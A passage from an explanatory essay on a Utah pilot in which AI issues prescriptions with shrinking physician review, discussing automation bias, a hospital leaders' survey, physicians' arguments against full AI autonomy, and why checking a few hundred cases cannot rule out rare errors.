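These limits also assume that the physician notices every error. A physician who sees the AI's prescription before forming her own view may approve it even when it is wrong, especially after seeing dozens of good ones. The pilot's results would be more reliable if some physicians judged the same patients without seeing the AI's prescriptions.

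*Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a November 2025 survey in which hospital leaders considered unsupervised AI risky where the stakes are high and preferred to use AI to support clinicians. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue against full autonomy even though they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They contend that a person must still weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the outcome, according to *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026).

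Their argument counts against the Utah pilot more than against retinopathy screening. A doctor can take responsibility for treating a patient's eyes without checking the photograph that led to the referral. In Utah, after the early stages, most patients will receive a prescription that no doctor has considered.

Applying Utah's thresholds to a rare and dangerous disease would prove little. If software missed one cancer in every 1,250 mammograms, a radiologist who carefully checked the first 500 would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no misses.
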